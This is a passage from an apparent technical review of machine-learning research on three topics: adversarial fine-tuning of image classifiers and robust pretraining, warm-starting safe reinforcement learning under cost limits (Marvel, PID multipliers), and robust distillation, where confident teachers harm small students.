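They justify the measure by arguing that real inputs may or may not be altered, and that clean and robust accuracy describe only the two extremes. The measure also separates models that score alike at both extremes but differ in between. However, a uniform average treats the size of the attack as random, whereas an attacker who can use 4/255 has no reason to stop at 1/255. The average also lets gains on unaltered images offset losses under the strongest attack, which a worst-case requirement does not allow. Ngnawé and colleagues allow for other weightings, and putting all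 the weight on the target attack size gives ordinary robust accuracy. Ordinary robust accuracy is the safer choice for a system that must withstand deliberate attack, and by that standard the gradual method made nine of the 30 models worse at 4/255.

### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem by starting from adversarially trained models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". They fine-tuned ResNet-50 at 8/255 from three starting points. On CUB, robust accuracy was 3.7% from random weights, 19.7% from an ordinary pretrained model and 26.6% from a robust one, and the order was the same on Caltech and Dogs. These figures support the weaker claim that a robust start is better than an ordinary one, which already gave most of the gain over random weights.

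The fixed attack may do less harm than Ngnawé and colleagues' results suggest. With ResNet-50 on CUB at 8/255, they got a robust accuracy of 8.3% from the fixed attack and 8.7% from the gradual one. Liu and colleagues got more than twice either figure with a fixed attack, starting from an ordinary pretrained model. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two teams used different optimisers and slightly different attacks, and Liu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search. Still, the large gap suggests that better settings might prevent part of the failure without any schedule.

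The case for robust pretraining is strongest when fine-tuning changes only a few weights. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared six fine-tuning methods at 8/255. When they trained only the final layer of an ordinary model, robust accuracy stayed below 5%, and no method that left most of the network frozen passed 20% on Caltech. If an attack can corrupt the features, a new final layer can do little to correct them. Using a CLIP model, pretrained on far more data, did not help. Ngnawé and colleagues updated every weight, so their results do not refute this finding.

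A little robustness in the starting model can be enough. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models for CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255 and varied the size used in pretraining. Plain adversarial fine-tuning reached a robust accuracy of 13.3% from an ordinary model, 26.3% from one pretrained at only 1/255, and 31.4% from one pretrained at 8/255. Their method, which handles the clean and adversarial goals in separate parts of the network, reached 27.2% from the ordinary model. But on a dataset of textures, it reached only 9.6% from the ordinary model, compared with 24.4% from the one pretrained at 1/255.

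Ngnawé and colleagues provide the most direct test of the word "indispensable", because they also fine-tuned robust models. The results for ConvNeXt at 4/255 were:

| Starting model and attack | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, robust | Cars, clean | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.6% | 4.5% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| Ordinary, gradual | 78.4% | 38.0% | 88.9% | 57.7% |
| CLIP, fixed | 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
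| CLIP, gradual | 81.7% | 50.7% | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| Robust, fixed | 78.3% | 62.0% | 86.1% | 68.4% |

On Aircraft, the gradual attack closed the gap in clean accuracy but left the ordinary model 24 points behind the robust one in accuracy under attack. On Cars, the CLIP model overtook the robust model on both measures. Robust pretraining is therefore not essential, though in most cases it still gives better protection at the target size. The schedule also helps less when the model starts out robust. On Aircraft at 8/255, it lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy from 48.0% to 36.5% and also reduced its expected robustness.

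The length of fine-tuning matters too. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Ngnawé's, fine-tuned 40 pretrained models with two loss functions on six small datasets, always at 4/255. Robust starting models took the top three places both when training lasted five epochs and when only the final layer was trained. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, an ordinary ConvNeXt came first and the best robust starting model came ninth out of 80 combinations of model and loss. But this ranking combines clean accuracy with performance under random damage, such as blur, and three kinds of attack, so it doesn't measure resistance to attack alone. Some of the ordinary models had also been pretrained on much larger datasets than the robust ones.

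The winning ConvNeXt averaged 66% across all these tests without a schedule. It was fine-tuned with TRADES, whose loss includes unaltered pictures from the first step. This may let the network start learning the task immediately, much as the attack-free epochs do in the gradual method, but Heuillet and colleagues did not test this explanation.

None of these teams counted the compute used for pretraining in their comparisons. Heuillet and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes fine-tuning take about ten times as much compute, and robust pretraining requires a similar increase on a far larger set of images. With the same total compute, an ordinary starting model could therefore have had much more pretraining, and the comparisons so far don't show which starting model would then perform better.

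Some methods produce robustness with less compute than full adversarial training, but they have limits. Yagoda (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, trained small classifiers on the frozen features of ordinary diffusion models. These classifiers gained some robustness without full adversarial training, but less than the best adversarially trained networks have. For CLIP models, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning works better when it keeps CLIP's original task of matching pictures to text than when it switches to class labels. That experiment used a perturbation size of only 1/255.

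The economic argument for robust pretraining is that one developer could pay for it and many others could use the result. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) suggests that the developer could recover the cost through licensing. Its theorems cover simplified transformers that adapt to a new task from a few unaltered examples, with no further training. In that setting, adversarial pretraining gives the best possible robustness as the problem grows large, and ordinary pretraining does not, even with unlimited data. The theorems do not cover developers who can afford adversarial fine-tuning for each task, the case Ngnawé and colleagues studied.

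## Warm starting: safe reinforcement learning from a policy learned offline

In the image experiments, most of the pretrained networks had never been trained to resist attacks, so the constraint was new. Reinforcement learning researchers have also tried warm starts from policies trained under a cost limit from the beginning, and these can fail too.

### Rewards, costs and two ways to learn

The constrained Markov decision process is a standard formal setting for maximising reward under a cost limit. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward and a cost for every step, and a cost limit. For a robot, the state might be its position and speed, the reward might be the distance it covers in a step, and the cost might be 1 for each step it spends in a forbidden zone. "Markov" means that the next state depends only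 on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards and costs.

Many algorithms learn two value functions, which estimate the consequences of an action:

Q(s, a) = expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy

Qc(s, a) = expected total cost after doing the same

With the penalty form introduced earlier, training pushes the policy towards actions with a high value of Q(s, a) − λQc(s, a). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier λ "a learned price of constraint violation". A good policy therefore needs reasonable estimates of both Q and Qc, and a suitable λ.

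In online learning, the program acts in its environment and learns from the results, so it makes real mistakes early on. In offline learning, it studies a fixed record of past behaviour and never acts. This avoids accidents during training, but the program can't try actions that are missing from the record. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues add in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a cost limit makes offline learning harder, because the program must also estimate from the record alone whether a new policy would stay within the limit.

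In an offline-to-online warm start, the program learns a policy from the record, then fine-tunes it by acting. Without a cost limit, this can save much of the early trial and error, but Chen and colleagues note that naive fine-tuning often gives poor results even then. Researchers have responded with methods that recalibrate the value estimates or balance old data against new. A cost limit adds a second value function and a multiplier, and both have to suit the new phase of training.

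### The Marvel experiments

Chen and colleagues tested warm starts on ten simulated tasks in which balls, cars and other simple robots run or circle. They set the cost limit at 20 and averaged each result over five random seeds. For the offline phase they mainly used CPQ, an algorithm that penalises unfamiliar actions, and for the online phase SAC-lag, which combines a standard learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier.

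The plain warm start copies the offline policy and both value functions into SAC-lag. Training from scratch uses SAC-lag with random initial weights. Marvel is Chen and colleagues' repaired warm start. These are the rewards and costs for six of the tasks, after 500 policy updates on the ball and car tasks and 4,000 on the other two:

| Task | Offline policy, reward / cost | From scratch | Warm start | Marvel |
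|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |

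In BallCircle, the warm-started policy's reward fell from 166.0 to 54.7 over the first 100 updates, and its cost fell to zero. By the end of training, its reward was only about ten points above the offline policy's, and a policy trained from scratch had overtaken it.

The warm start did better elsewhere. In CarRun, its reward was almost 100 higher than with training from scratch, and it met the cost limit, which the offline policy had exceeded. In HalfCheetah, its reward was lower than with training from scratch, but it met the cost limit and training from scratch did not.

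A warm start from an offline policy that meets the cost limit can still end over it, as happened in BallRun and CarCircle. The violations were larger when Chen and colleagues replaced CPQ with BEAR-lag, an offline algorithm that uses a multiplier. In BallCircle, the cost rose from 19.0 for the offline policy to 100.0 at the end of the warm start, and in CarRun it rose from 17.0 to 50.1.

Training from scratch would probably have done better with more training. A standard software library trains SAC-lag in BallCircle for 1.5 million interactions, while Chen and colleagues report using 120,000. Their comparison tests which method works best when interactions are scarce, which is the usual reason for a warm start.

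They also added a multiplier to other researchers' methods for warm starts without a cost limit. Two of these, JSRL and PEX, keep the offline policy as a guide while a new one learns. In BallCircle, JSRL ended with a reward of 1.6 at a cost of 165.4, and PEX with a reward of −4.3 at a cost of 39.9. A third, SO2, is designed to improve the value estimates, and its reward was 58.4. Results on other tasks were more mixed. SO2 reached a reward of 522.2 within the cost limit in CarRun, and PEX had the best result in AntCircle. So methods that make warm starts work for reward alone sometimes work under a cost limit, but not dependably.

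### Value estimates that discourage exploration

Chen and colleagues trace the excessive caution to the cost estimates. Most steps in the offline data are safe and have zero cost, so the estimated cost of actions in the data is very low. Offline algorithms are also designed to raise the estimated cost of actions outside the data, which they cannot test. This is sensible while the program cannot act, but once it can, the same estimates keep it close to its old behaviour.

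In a constructed example, a familiar action has an estimated reward of 5 and an estimated cost of 0. An unfamiliar action would earn a reward of 8 at a true cost of 2, but its estimated cost is 20. With λ at 0.65, the familiar action scores 5 and the unfamiliar one scores 8 − 0.65 × 20 = −5. With its true cost, the unfamiliar action would score 8 − 0.65 × 2 = 6.7. Because the policy avoids the unfamiliar action, it collects no experience that could correct the estimate.

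To measure the errors, Chen and colleagues compared the learned values with results from simulated runs of the offline policy. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Order matters more than exact size here, because the policy only has to pick the better action. The table gives the correlations before and after their correction, for starting points taken from the data and chosen at random:

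| Estimate and starting point | BallCircle, before | BallCircle, after | CarRun, before | CarRun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, from the data | −0.39 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Reward, random | −0.24 | 0.57 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Cost, from the data | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Cost, random | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

Seven of the eight correlations were negative before the correction, so the estimates tended to rank better actions below worse ones. The reward estimates were as poor as the cost estimates. One likely reason is that CPQ counts future reward only for actions whose estimated cost is below a threshold, so errors in the cost estimates can spread to the reward estimates.

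### A multiplier that does not carry over

The second problem is that offline training can leave the multiplier, λ, far from the value needed online. In BallCircle, BEAR-lag ended its offline training with λ at about 1,500, whereas SAC-lag needed only about 0.65 online. The multiplier sets the weight of cost relative to reward, so it depends on the scales of both. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times larger. If offline training distorts the estimates of reward and cost, a multiplier that balanced them offline can be far too large or too small online.

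The usual update corrects such an error slowly, because each round changes λ only by the step size times the gap between cost and limit.

Suppose that λ starts at 1,500, the step size is 0.01 and the limit is 20. With λ that high, almost any cost outweighs any reward, so the policy's cost falls to zero, which is 20 below the limit. Each update then lowers λ by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. This is the largest decrease possible at this step size, because cost cannot fall below zero. After 500 updates, λ would still be 1,400, and reaching 0.65 would take about 7,500. The same descent would take about 750,000 updates at a step size of 0.0001, which Chen and colleagues list for their own experiments.

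If λ starts too low, the policy may instead break the limit for much of the time λ takes to rise. For a policy with a cost of 90 and a step size of 0.0001, each update adds 0.007 to λ, so λ needs about 93 updates to go from 0 to 0.65.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the plain warm starts began with a multiplier of zero, not 1,500, so an oversized multiplier cannot explain their caution in BallCircle. The warm start improved when given a good initial multiplier found by trial, but it still fell well short of Marvel, so the value estimates were a separate problem. Finding a good multiplier in advance is also difficult, because no theory reliably predicts it.

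### Re-estimating values and controlling the multiplier

Marvel corrects the value functions before any online training. It holds the offline policy π₀ fixed and returns to the offline data, this time without the penalty on unfamiliar actions. For each recorded step, from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) towards:

r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π₀(a′|s′) ]

Here a′ is an action the offline policy would choose in s′. The last term, entropy, raises the estimate where the policy's choice is uncertain. The same procedure, with the recorded cost in place of r, corrects Qc. Chen and colleagues set α twice as high for reward as for cost, which encourages exploration.

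They prove a bound on the remaining error for the states and actions that the offline policy visits. One part comes from the initial estimates and is multiplied by the discount factor γ in each round. With their γ of 0.99, less than 1% of this part is left after 500 rounds. The other part depends on the amount of data and how well it covers the policy's behaviour, and further rounds do not remove it.

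This second part is a weakness. Chemingui and colleagues designed their method to avoid evaluating policies from recorded data, because they regard it as unstable and prone to error. The CarRun correlations stayed close to zero for random starting points, which gives some support to that worry. Chen and colleagues found that the corrected estimates were too optimistic outside the data, but they see an advantage in this because it leads the policy to explore.

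That exploration can push the policy over the safety limit. In CarRun, Marvel started from a policy trained offline with BEAR-lag, whose cost was 17.0. At update 100 the cost was 60.0, three times the limit. On a physical robot, those violations would have happened in the real world. The cost fell to 19.2 by update 500.

Tests in BallCircle compared versions of the correction with parts left out. Correcting both value functions gave a reward of 603.9 with the entropy term and 511.3 without it. Correcting only the reward estimates gave 364.7, and correcting only the cost estimates gave 64.1, so errors in the reward estimates mattered at least as much here as the cost errors that the researchers emphasise. Learning new value functions from random weights gave a reward of just 1.2 at a cost of 51.0, so the original value functions still held useful information despite their errors.

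Marvel's second repair replaces the multiplier update with a feedback controller of a kind common in engineering, called PID after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = Kp × current excess over the limit + Ki × sum of past excesses + Kd × recent rise in cost

The result cannot fall below zero. The first term responds at once to a violation, the middle term acts as the ordinary update, and the third responds when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. Marvel also adjusts the three strengths during training. It raises Kp and Ki when the average cost is over the limit and lowers them when it is under, and it raises Kd when the cost fluctuates a lot. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for every task.

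Both repairs were necessary. With corrected values and the ordinary multiplier update, the policy explored but took much longer to bring its cost down. With the controller alone, learning went much as it did with the plain warm start. With corrected values and a controller of fixed strength, the average cost was near the limit, but the cost often went well above it during training.

According to the paper's main text, all the baselines used the new controller, but according to an appendix, the plain warm start did not. This contradiction is less serious because adding the controller alone changed little in the ablation. Marvel itself hardly improved either reward or cost in AntRun, and training from scratch finished slightly ahead of it in BallRun.

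Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) also report, in *FOSP*, that directly fine-tuning an offline safe policy usually harms both performance and safety. They blame the number of competing constraints, such as staying safe while staying close to the recorded behaviour. Their method keeps the offline policy, trains a second one beside it, and chooses between the two policies' actions by estimated value. It also uses a learned model that predicts the results of actions. They report almost no safety violations in simulation and successful trials on a real robot arm.

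PEX uses the same two-policy idea but did badly in most of Chen and colleagues' tests. The difference may come from the offline training, where Cao and colleagues avoid estimating the value of unfamiliar actions. Neither team tested the other's complete method, so it is unclear which repair is better.

### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier can cause trouble even without a warm start. Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate, or overshoot the limit and settle slowly, in most of the robot tasks they tried. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so it responds late. Suppose the limit is 20, the step size is 0.01 and the cost over five rounds is 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20. The multiplier rises by 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. It is highest when the cost has returned to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down. It relaxes only after the cost has spent some time below the limit, and then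 the cost rises again.

A larger step size reduced the oscillations but also the reward, because the multiplier swung between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept the reward high over a wide range of step sizes. The delay is hard to remove without losing theoretical guarantees, because the usual proofs that these methods reach a good policy assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. This makes a bad initial multiplier especially harmful.

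Later tests of PID controllers gave mixed results. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, reports that PID control markedly reduced the worst violations on four tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car must reach a goal, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the ordinary version.

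In the largest comparison, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues carried out 2,480 training runs on eight tasks. They tried 25 fixed multipliers on each task, then compared the best one with the ordinary update and a PID controller at two cost limits. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the limit, and no method was consistently best, which helps explain the disagreement.

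On one task, where a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, the ordinary update met a limit of 10 with an average cost of 9.1, but the PID controller's cost was 27.5. At a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded it. On another task with the same limit, the PID controller complied and earned the most reward. Spoor and colleagues tested it at only one setting and without the derivative term, so better tuning might have helped it. Results also varied widely across ten seeds, so a method can comply on average even if some of its policies don't. The researchers ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

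Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID settings rarely transfer from one task to another. Their controller continuously estimates whatever is disturbing the cost, including changes in the policy itself, and compensates for it. During training on a task in which a car pushes an object, a standard algorithm violated the limit 68% of the time with the ordinary update, 62% with PID control and 42% with the new controller.

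The new controller also starts with a limit equal to the policy's current cost and gradually tightens it to the real limit, like the gradual attack schedule for image classifiers. On a racing-car task, removing this feature raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. The approach allows some violations early in training so that there are fewer later. It still needs tuning, since changing one of the controller's settings from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate on the same task from 20% to 70%.

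More multipliers make the problem harder. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says instability is widely recognised as a problem even with a single multiplier and reports that it gets worse when a neural network supplies a different multiplier for each state. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control on a task with several cost limits and found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs reasonably steady near the limits.

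## Distillation: when a more robust teacher makes a worse student

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs, without copying its weights as a warm start does. For each picture, the teacher outputs a list of probabilities, such as 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% for everything else. The whole list contains more information than the correct label because it also shows which classes look alike. Learning to reproduce it usually makes a small network more accurate than training on labels alone.

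Distillation is especially appealing when a small network must also be robust. Adversarial training works best on large networks, but developers often need small ones for phones and vehicles. They would therefore like to train one large robust model and copy its behaviour into many small ones.

### What a student inherits

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ordinary distillation passes a teacher's robustness to its student. They trained MobileNetV2, a small network, to reproduce the outputs of four teachers on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The WRN-34-10 teachers have about 20 times as many weights as the student.

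| Teacher | Teacher, clean / robust | Student, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75% / 0.0% | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WRN-34-10, adversarial training | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.6% / 21.69% |

The ordinary teacher's student inherited its accuracy but no robustness, since the teacher had none. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 passed on most of its robustness, even though its student was trained without any attacked pictures. The two larger teachers were more robust, but their students inherited much less robustness. One of these students was more accurate on unaltered pictures than its teacher, which suggests that it relied on fragile features the teacher had learned to ignore.

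A student can match its teacher on unaltered pictures and still behave differently on slightly altered ones. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained the student on adversarially altered pictures to reproduce the teacher's output on the originals. With the adversarially trained ResNet-18 as teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 50.22%, higher than the teacher's.

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) also used the teacher's probabilities to construct the attacks. Its method, RSLAD, gave a ResNet-18 student a robust accuracy of 51.49% against AutoAttack, close to the teacher's 53.08% and higher than the 49.23% for TRADES without a teacher. Distillation therefore worked under the constraint once researchers had adapted it, but these teachers were only moderately robust by later standards.

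### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Much stronger teachers have since become available. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) tested 15 of them from a public leaderboard, using RSLAD with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The table shows four of these teachers. The last column gives the share of transferable examples, which is explained below.

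| Teacher's design | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's fall from its peak | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |

The most robust teacher's student did eight points worse than the least robust teacher's student. Without any teacher, the same small network reached 46.46% with TRADES and 40.85% with plain adversarial training. A developer who picked the teacher at the top of the leaderboard would therefore have done better using TRADES without distillation. The students of the two harmful teachers also showed robust overfitting, while the other two students hardly declined.

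As its teacher gets stronger, a student improves up to a point and then gets worse. Lee and Chung credit Zi and colleagues with reporting this pattern, known as robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning the student is too small to imitate a much larger teacher.

Capacity gaps also occur without a safety constraint. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a given student has a best teacher size, and that teachers above that size produce a worse student. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the best teacher also depends on how much training the student receives.

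But size doesn't explain Lee and Chung's results. Four of their 15 teachers are the same size, all WRN-28-10, yet their students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.08% to 49.56%. The WRN-70-16 teacher in the table has seven times as many weights and produced a better student than any of those four. Another teacher had the same ResNet-18 design as its student, so there was no size gap. Its robust accuracy was 55.54%, but its student reached only 45.33%, less than TRADES achieved without a teacher.

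### Confidence and transferable examples

The harmful teachers also kept almost total confidence in the correct class when Lee and Chung tested them on images altered to attack the student. The helpful teachers usually chose the correct class too, but with much less confidence.

Distillation loses most of its benefit when the teacher is nearly certain of its answers. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, its output is practically the same as the ordinary label, so training the student on it is much like plain adversarial training.

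To isolate the effect of confidence, Lee and Chung took the helpful WRN-70-16 teacher and mixed the true label into its outputs in increasing proportions. They trained students on different halves of the data and measured how much the students' predictions disagreed under attack. Disagreement rose steadily with the share of the true label, and robust overfitting tended to be worse where disagreement was higher. This is better evidence than comparing separate teachers, because only the confidence of the outputs changed.

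The main measure compares the teacher's outputs on three versions of a picture: the original, one altered to attack the student, and one altered to attack the teacher. An example is transferable if the teacher's output on the second version is at least as close to its output on the third as to its output on the first. The student's attack must therefore affect the teacher much as an attack designed for the teacher would, but it need not make the teacher misclassify the picture. The two harmful teachers still classified about 99% of the attacked training pictures correctly.

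Across the 15 teachers, students were generally more robust when more pictures were transferable. In another test, Lee and Chung trained a student of the 73.71% teacher on all 50,000 pictures for 90 epochs, then continued with only part of the data. Robust accuracy was 44.00% with only the 4,839 transferable pictures, almost the same as the 44.42% with the full set, and 43.05% with the other 45,161. So the transferable pictures were far more useful per picture, but discarding the rest did not make the student more robust than training on the full set.

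### Pictures that a small network cannot learn

Transferability helps identify a bad teacher but doesn't explain how such a teacher harms the student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) call such indicators symptoms and trace the harm to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each network at the epoch where its robust accuracy peaked. An image belongs to the robustly unlearnable set if all 60 networks misclassified it under attack.

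Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. Since larger networks can learn most of these images, mislabelling or damage cannot be the main reason small networks fail on them.

A small network can still memorise the unlearnable pictures. Lee and Chung shuffled their labels and trained ResNet-18 on the result with plain adversarial training. Its robust accuracy on those pictures reached nearly 100%, and its robust accuracy on test pictures followed the same path as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable pictures severely reduced test performance. The network had evidently learned nothing useful from the unlearnable pictures even when their labels were correct.

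### A model with two features

Lee and Chung explain the teacher's role with a simplified mathematical model. Each picture belongs to one of two classes and consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. In most training pictures the signal is a feature u, which the student can detect. A few pictures are unlearnable because their signal is a feature v, which the student cannot detect. The permitted attack is too weak to erase either feature.

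Both teachers can detect u. One can also detect v, so it is nearly certain of the correct class on the unlearnable pictures. The other cannot, and gives each class a probability of 50%. The confident teacher is therefore the better classifier. For each picture, the training signal on the student's output is:

p − q

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the correct class on the attacked picture, and q is the probability the teacher assigns to it on the original. Training raises p when p − q is negative and lowers it when p − q is positive. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, derive the same expression for any number of classes.

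On a picture that contains u, q is close to 1 with either teacher. As the student learns to detect u, p rises towards 1 and the training signal fades. On a picture that contains v, p starts near 0.5. With the uncertain teacher, q is also 0.5, so the difference between p and q is about zero and the picture has almost no effect on the student.

With the confident teacher, the difference stays at about −0.5 because the student cannot use v. The student can raise p only by responding to the random noise in that picture, and after enough training it memorises it. Plain adversarial training has the same effect, since using the true label amounts to setting q to 1.

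Memorised noise makes the student vulnerable to attack on new pictures. An attacker can add a little of the memorised pattern and outweigh the signal from u, even though the student has learned u correctly. Lee and Chung prove that, under attack, the confident teacher's student misclassifies about half or more of new pictures containing u, which is no better than guessing. With the uncertain teacher, the student's error rate under attack approaches zero.

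The proof depends on strong assumptions. The student is a two-layer network whose weights can never respond to v, so the proof assumes the student's limited capacity instead of deriving it. Attacks during training can change only the patch with the signal. There are very few unlearnable pictures, each patch contains far more numbers than there are training examples, and the confident teacher's predictions are almost perfectly certain. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher covers only a limited training time, though this is long enough for memorisation to happen in the other cases.

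Experiments with real images support the main prediction. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust accuracy on test images fell under plain adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but stayed steady with an uncertain teacher.

Like the capacity gap, this theory involves the student's capacity, but it attributes the harm to the teacher being confident on pictures that the student cannot learn. Large teachers differ in how often they do this. The theory doesn't directly explain why the ResNet-18 teacher was harmful, since that teacher presumably had the same limits as its student. One possible explanation is memorisation. When Lee and Chung used one ResNet-18 to teach another, a teacher from the epoch with the best robust accuracy reduced robust overfitting, while one from the end of the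 same run made it worse.

### The constraint creates the problem

The number of unlearnable pictures depends on how strict the constraint is. Lee and Chung repeated their experiments with ResNet-18 at five perturbation sizes. The uncertain teacher here has a robust accuracy of 56.94%, and the confident teacher has 63.38%.

| Perturbation size | Unlearnable pictures | Student's robust accuracy, uncertain teacher | Student's robust accuracy, confident teacher |
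|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

The choice between these teachers makes less than a point of difference at 2/255, where hardly any pictures are unlearnable, but almost 14 points at 8/255. A developer who tested teachers under a mild constraint could therefore choose one that fails under a strict constraint. Clean accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since across five distillation methods at 8/255, students averaged 84.33% on unaltered pictures with a confident teacher and 85.10% with an uncertain one.

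### Choosing a teacher or reweighting the examples

Lee and Chung propose choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on the unlearnable pictures, measured as entropy. Entropy is 0 when a model is certain and about 2.30 when it assigns ten classes equal probability. Instead of training 60 networks to find these pictures, a developer can train one small network adversarially and use the pictures it gets wrong under attack at its best epoch. In tests with 19 public teachers, this entropy correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was a poor predictor.

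Across the same five methods, students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. Students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.882 averaged 50.59%, although that teacher's own robust accuracy was lower (57.71% versus 66.10%).

Early stopping would remove part of this ten-point difference. Under a 20-step attack, one group of students fell 7.23 points from its peak to end at 42.46%, while the other fell 0.53 points to end at 54.97%. The gap was therefore about six points at the peaks, compared with 12.5 at the end of training.

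High entropy is useful only in a teacher that is already robust, since an uninformative model that gives every class the same probability would have the highest entropy. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become without a teacher.

Sometimes a developer has no choice of teacher. For that case, Lee and Chung had earlier proposed weighting each training example by the teacher's entropy on the attacked picture, so that examples with near-certain answers count for little. They compared this with older methods on ResNet-18, averaging each result over three runs:

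| Method | With the 73.71% teacher | With the 63.38% teacher |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 44.42% | 40.57% |
| IGDM, the best older method for both teachers | 44.94% | 44.76% |
| Reweighting | 50.34% | 50.35% |

Lee and Chung's reweighting method raised robust accuracy by about six points over RSLAD with the first teacher and about ten with the second. The full method also includes weight averaging, which the older methods in the table lack. When Lee and Chung added averaging to IGDM, its robust accuracy with the 63.38% teacher rose to 48.18%. The rest of their method therefore contributed about two points beyond the best older method, and averaging accounts for much of the remaining improvement.

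Choosing a suitable teacher still worked better than correcting for a bad one. With the 57.71% teacher, students reached 52.55% using IGDM and 52.69% using reweighting. Even with reweighting, the student of the most robust teacher available scored more than two points lower.

The problem is also less severe on some other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small network reached 13.33% with TRADES and no teacher. With a strong teacher, it reached between 17.73% and 22.52% using older distillation methods, and 23.42% using reweighting. A confident teacher can therefore be much better than none, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show that strong teachers are harmful in general.

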